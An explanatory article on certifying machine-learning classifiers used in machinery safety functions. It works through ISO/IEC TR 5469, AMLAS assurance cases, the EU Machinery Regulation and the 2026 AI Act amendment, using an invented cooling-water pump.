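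The most detailed official treatment of the problem is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It distinguishes the program that runs a network from the numbers inside it. Engineers can develop and check the program like any other software. The existing standards may also work for the numbers if they come from a simple model and an engineer can analyse them. But the numbers in a large neural network, which hold most of what the system has learned about the application, are often too complex for anyone to understand or verify.

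In a table of software design techniques, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges a system after a fault, has the same ratings. Both entries are older than modern neural networks, but together they come close to describing a classifier that selects a new controller. A team can still use a technique that is "not recommended" if it gives its reasons and the assessor agrees. The IEC has been preparing a third edition for several years, so engineers should settle early which edition their assessor will apply.

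### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 gives an example classification scheme with two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes the AI's role in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the invented pump |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and automatic decisions are possible | The classifier shuts down the cooled equipment |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network checks the trip's flow sensor and reports wear |
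| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A network proposes the trip's flow limit, and engineers fix it |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | A network helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The classifier switches pumps and so changes how often the trip must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated so that it has no effect | The classifier sends messages through a read-only connection |

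The technology class describes how well engineers can justify the AI. The existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they are enough only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. One product can contain several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

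At level D, the existing standards are sufficient for all three classes because the isolation keeps the system safe. At levels A1 to C, a Class II network needs extra requirements, and the report identifies no adequate set for a Class III network. A plant that wants its classifier to switch pumps at level C therefore still has to show that the network belongs in Class II, or isolate it well enough to reach level D.

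The table also limits levels A1 to C to networks trained during development, and allows learning during operation only at D. Elsewhere the text is less strict, calling for very careful consideration before using a system that keeps changing at levels A to C. Under either wording, the plant's case is much easier to make if the network is frozen.

For a Class II network, the report divides the AI system into three stages: acquiring data, drawing knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing new inputs into outputs. At each stage, engineers list the properties they want, then the topics that affect them, then detailed methods, and finally the criteria for accepting the result. For the invented pump, one desirable property at the data stage is that the recordings cover the bearings the pump will use. One method is to split the data by bearing, and an acceptance criterion might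 be that no bearing appears in both the training set and the test set. At the processing stage, a desirable property might be timely results, and the criterion might be that the network produces a label every 10 seconds on the plant's own controller.

According to a note under the report's diagram of the three stages, the diagram leaves out the feedback that arises when an AI system changes the real-world situation. A closed-loop classifier creates this feedback. Engineers who follow the diagram should add a path from the output back to the data, with its own properties and tests. Otherwise, their analysis will cover only a classifier that monitors machinery without controlling it.

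ISO and IEC are developing the report into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says Part 1 contains requirements and is to be used with the existing functional safety standards. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* gives 6 May 2024 as the date Part 1 was registered as a project. Part 2 contains guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, an entry by Serbia's standards institute, ISS. The committee still has to deal with the comments and approve a final text, so a purchase contract that cites Part 3 should specify which draft.

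### Classifying three versions of the pump

If the hypothetical classifier only advises, it belongs at level D, provided that it has read-only access and the plant's safety calculation doesn't count it as reducing risk. If operators act on its messages so often that the low-flow trip is needed less often, level C is the safer choice. TR 5469 cautions that a human supervisor doesn't always reduce the risk enough and can add to it. Its example is a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because the car seems too cautious, not knowing there is black ice on the road.

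A classifier that switches pumps, with an independent trip behind it, is at level C. The example for that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. But level C covers only AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the plant claims the tenfold reduction from the earlier calculation, the risk is acceptable only while the classifier achieves that reduction, so the same software and wiring look more like A1. To stay at level C, the plant has to make the trip ten times more reliable instead, perhaps by adding a second flow switch and testing both switches more often.

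If the classifier itself performs the trip, it is at level A1, and the case for using it depends on whether the network is in Class II or Class III. Earlier tests on new bearings and reduced speeds make Class II hard to defend for a classifier that reads only vibration. A flow switch measures the hazard directly and fits the existing standards, so the plant would also have to explain why it didn't use one.

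### An assurance case for the pump

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, provides a template for writing one for the parts of a system that use machine learning. It is aimed mainly at networks trained in advance on labelled data, and each of its six stages has a standard pattern of argument for the engineers to fill in.

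The sketch below is for the invented pump with automatic switching and an independent trip, in a plant that claims the tenfold reduction.

| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The switch command must go out within 100 seconds in at least 9 faults out of 10 | Hazard analysis and the risk calculation | The analysts may have missed a hazard |
| Requirements | The network must give three alarms in a row within ten windows, at every permitted speed | Timing calculation | Misses may cluster |
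| Data | The recordings represent the faults, bearings and speeds that the pump will meet | Inventory of recordings, split by bearing | Few natural faults, and few recordings made after an automatic action |
| Training | Engineers chose the network without using the test data | Training log | Someone may have looked at the test results and adjusted the settings |
| Verification | The frozen network meets the requirement on new faults | 29 independent faults without a miss | The test faults may be easier than real ones |
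| Deployment | The network behaves in the plant as it did in the tests | Closed-loop tests and shadow mode | A repair can change the signal |

The data claim is the weakest. By the earlier formula, detecting 29 faults without a miss is enough to claim fewer than 1 miss in 10, and a fleet of 100 such pumps would supply that many faults in under four months. A company with one pump would have to create most of its faults artificially, and Knap and colleagues showed how badly a network trained on artificial damage can do on natural damage. Training and verification can't fix this because both use faults from the same collection, so a network could pass every test and still miss the way bearings fail in this particular pump.

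The plant can strengthen that step by collecting data on natural faults from similar pumps, but more documents won't help. Alternatively, it can rely less on the classifier by dropping the tenfold claim and improving the trip. A missed fault would then still cost money, but it would no longer invalidate the safety argument.

Plant safety then depends on the trip, and an assurance case that covers only the network could miss a weakness in the trip. If the trip and the controller share a flow sensor, and that sensor sticks at "full flow", the controller can stop the only working pump while the trip detects nothing wrong. The controller and the trip need separate flow sensors, and the assurance case should include a test with one of them stuck.

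AMLAS doesn't say how much evidence is enough. Two assessors could fill in the same template and disagree about whether 29 faults from other pumps should count, so the engineers should agree on this with their assessor before collecting the faults.

### The Machinery Regulation and frozen networks

The main EU law for machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use.

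Adding a classifier to an existing machine can also make the plant a manufacturer, if the change is a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Letting a classifier stop the hypothetical pump could create a new hazard. If the plant addresses that hazard by reprogramming the existing safety controller, the change probably meets the definition. A low-flow switch with its own wiring may leave the existing safety controls untouched, which is a legal as well as a technical reason to prefer it.

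Several technical requirements match precautions from earlier sections. Errors in the control logic and lost network connections must not lead to hazardous situations. The machine must identify its safety software and record interventions in it, and the log of safety software versions must stay available for five years after each upload. Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year and, where relevant, explain its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

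That phrase matters most in Part A of Annex I, which lists products that a manufacturer can't certify alone. The list includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law, must assess everything in Part A. If a machine has such a system built in, the listing covers only that system. A classifier that only helps a maintenance planner is outside the list because it performs no safety function.

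The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that learned from data and then stopped learning. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does. On this reading, a system qualifies if it can adapt its behaviour based on learning, even if all the learning took place before the sale. Intertek also notes that only a small subset of AI applications keep learning in operation, which supports its argument because a narrower reading would cover very few systems. A notified body is also useful for a frozen network, because the manufacturer can't fully inspect what the network has learned.

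The regulation's wording counts against Intertek's reading, because a frozen network doesn't evolve in any ordinary sense. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise over the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and it restricts changes that the machine makes to its own rules during a "learning phase". Both passages make most sense for a product that changes after it leaves the factory. Intertek's reading would also bring more work to companies that test and certify products, as Intertek does, but that doesn't make it wrong.

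The narrow reading fits the regulation's text better, but manufacturers shouldn't base sales plans on it yet. The Commission is still preparing its own guide to the regulation. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, published by the compliance software seller IBF Solutions, reports that the expert group endorsed four draft chapters on 5 November 2026. The draft on AI safety functions wasn't among them because the editors hadn't agreed on it. The Commission's guide also won't be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text.

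For a classifier that acts as the trip, the answer may make little difference to certification. "Logic units to ensure safety functions" are in Part B of the same annex. According to the European Commission's minutes, manufacturers can certify Part B products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet its law) that cover every relevant requirement. As of August 2026, no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation dealt with AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risks. A company selling a frozen classifier as a safety logic unit would therefore probably need a notified body on either reading.

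### What the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its most demanding product rules are for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to apply directly to machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Little of the Act applies directly to high-risk systems in Section B products, apart from the test for what counts as high-risk and a rule on real-world trials.

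The requirements are meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, a kind of secondary law, that add them to the Regulation's Annex III, and these acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those under the AI Act.

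Machinery gets no extra time compared with other products, because the amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products that remain in Section A to 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027, so for about 18 months manufacturers will have to meet its general safety requirements without the detailed AI rules.

### Testing the pump against "safety component"

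An AI system in a machine is high-risk under the AI Act if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product is of a kind that requires third-party assessment.

Under the amended definition, a part is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Recital 7, part of the explanatory introduction, says that the provider determines the intended purpose and that systems intended only for user assistance, optimisation, automation or convenience perform no safety function. A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of such tasks, but the next paragraph, Article 6(1b), includes them if their failure would endanger health and safety.

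| Version of the invented pump | Intended purpose | Would failure endanger people? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | User assistance | Not while the trip and the fitters' rounds continue | Probably not |
| Switching, with an independent trip | Automation, to avoid lost production | Only if the trip also fails, or the shutdown is itself dangerous | Arguable |
| The classifier as the trip | Preventing harm | Yes | Yes |

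The middle version shows why a supplier can't settle the question by calling the classifier "automation" in its brochure. Suppose the classifier mistakenly stops the running pump while the standby is out of service, and the equipment the pump cools can injure someone if the flow stops. This failure endangers people unless the trip shuts the equipment down. The amendment doesn't specify whether to judge a failure with the other safeguards working or without them, and this case depends on the answer. A cautious supplier would judge it without them, or at least record why the trip is independent.

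It is also unclear whether the rules cover a classifier whose failure could wreck the pump but hurt nobody. The definition mentions property, so it seems to cover this classifier. But Article 6(1a) may exclude it as pure automation, and Article 6(1b), which mentions only health and safety, doesn't clearly reverse that exclusion.

A safety component is high-risk only if it also meets the assessment condition. An ordinary cooling-water pump isn't on the Machinery Regulation's list. Such a pump with a built-in classifier that performs a safety function is listed in Part A only if the classifier counts as self-evolving. So whether the classifier has to meet the high-risk rules in 2028 can also depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is unsettled.

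### Arguments for and against the change

Machinery makers wanted a single set of rules because a vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near would have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, with overlapping documents and possibly two assessments. The amendment reflects much of this argument. According to its introduction, delays in standards and national arrangements had already made compliance more burdensome than expected, and the particular nature of machinery justifies sector-specific rules. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI part and the complete machine.

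Assessing the whole machine also makes engineering sense because, as the pump example shows, the safety of an AI component depends on the standby, the trip and the sensors around it. An assessor who examines the whole machine is more likely to notice a shared flow sensor than one who examines only the network.

Trade unions are more critical. The European Trade Union Confederation has attacked the Commission's omnibus proposals, which included this amendment, as deregulation that weakens protection for workers to cut companies' costs. The legal texts partly support this criticism in the case of machinery. Under the AI Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system at work must assign competent people to oversee it and must tell the affected workers and their representatives before putting it into use. These duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. They also aren't on the list of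 provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, because that list deals with the product and its manufacturer.

Workers still have some protection, because EU and national workplace law requires employers to assess the risks of their equipment and to consult staff on safety. But those rules were written for work equipment in general, so a works council that wants to know what a classifier may do to a machine will have a less specific right to cite.

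Whether the change lowers the level of protection depends on delegated acts that the Commission still has to adopt. The amendment requires a level consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, but says the actual effect will depend on what the acts contain. If they are late, the general requirements of the Machinery Regulation will have to provide that protection alone for longer.

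### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the EU's certification of machinery before sale, so most of the responsibility falls on the employer. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Plants that hold large amounts of listed dangerous chemicals must also analyse the hazards of the process, review most changes before making them and show that their equipment follows generally accepted good engineering practice. The regulator has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice. If the invented pump cooled a chemical reactor covered by these rules, the plant would have to review the change before moving the classifier from warnings to automatic switching.

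In Great Britain, the rules for selling machinery still follow the old EU directive, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's current rules. British suppliers who export to the EU have to meet the new regulation. Employers' central duty is to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they have to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A separately wired low-flow switch costs little compared with a 200,000-euro pump failure, let alone an injury, so a British plant that left it out because the classifier tested well would have trouble defending the decision.
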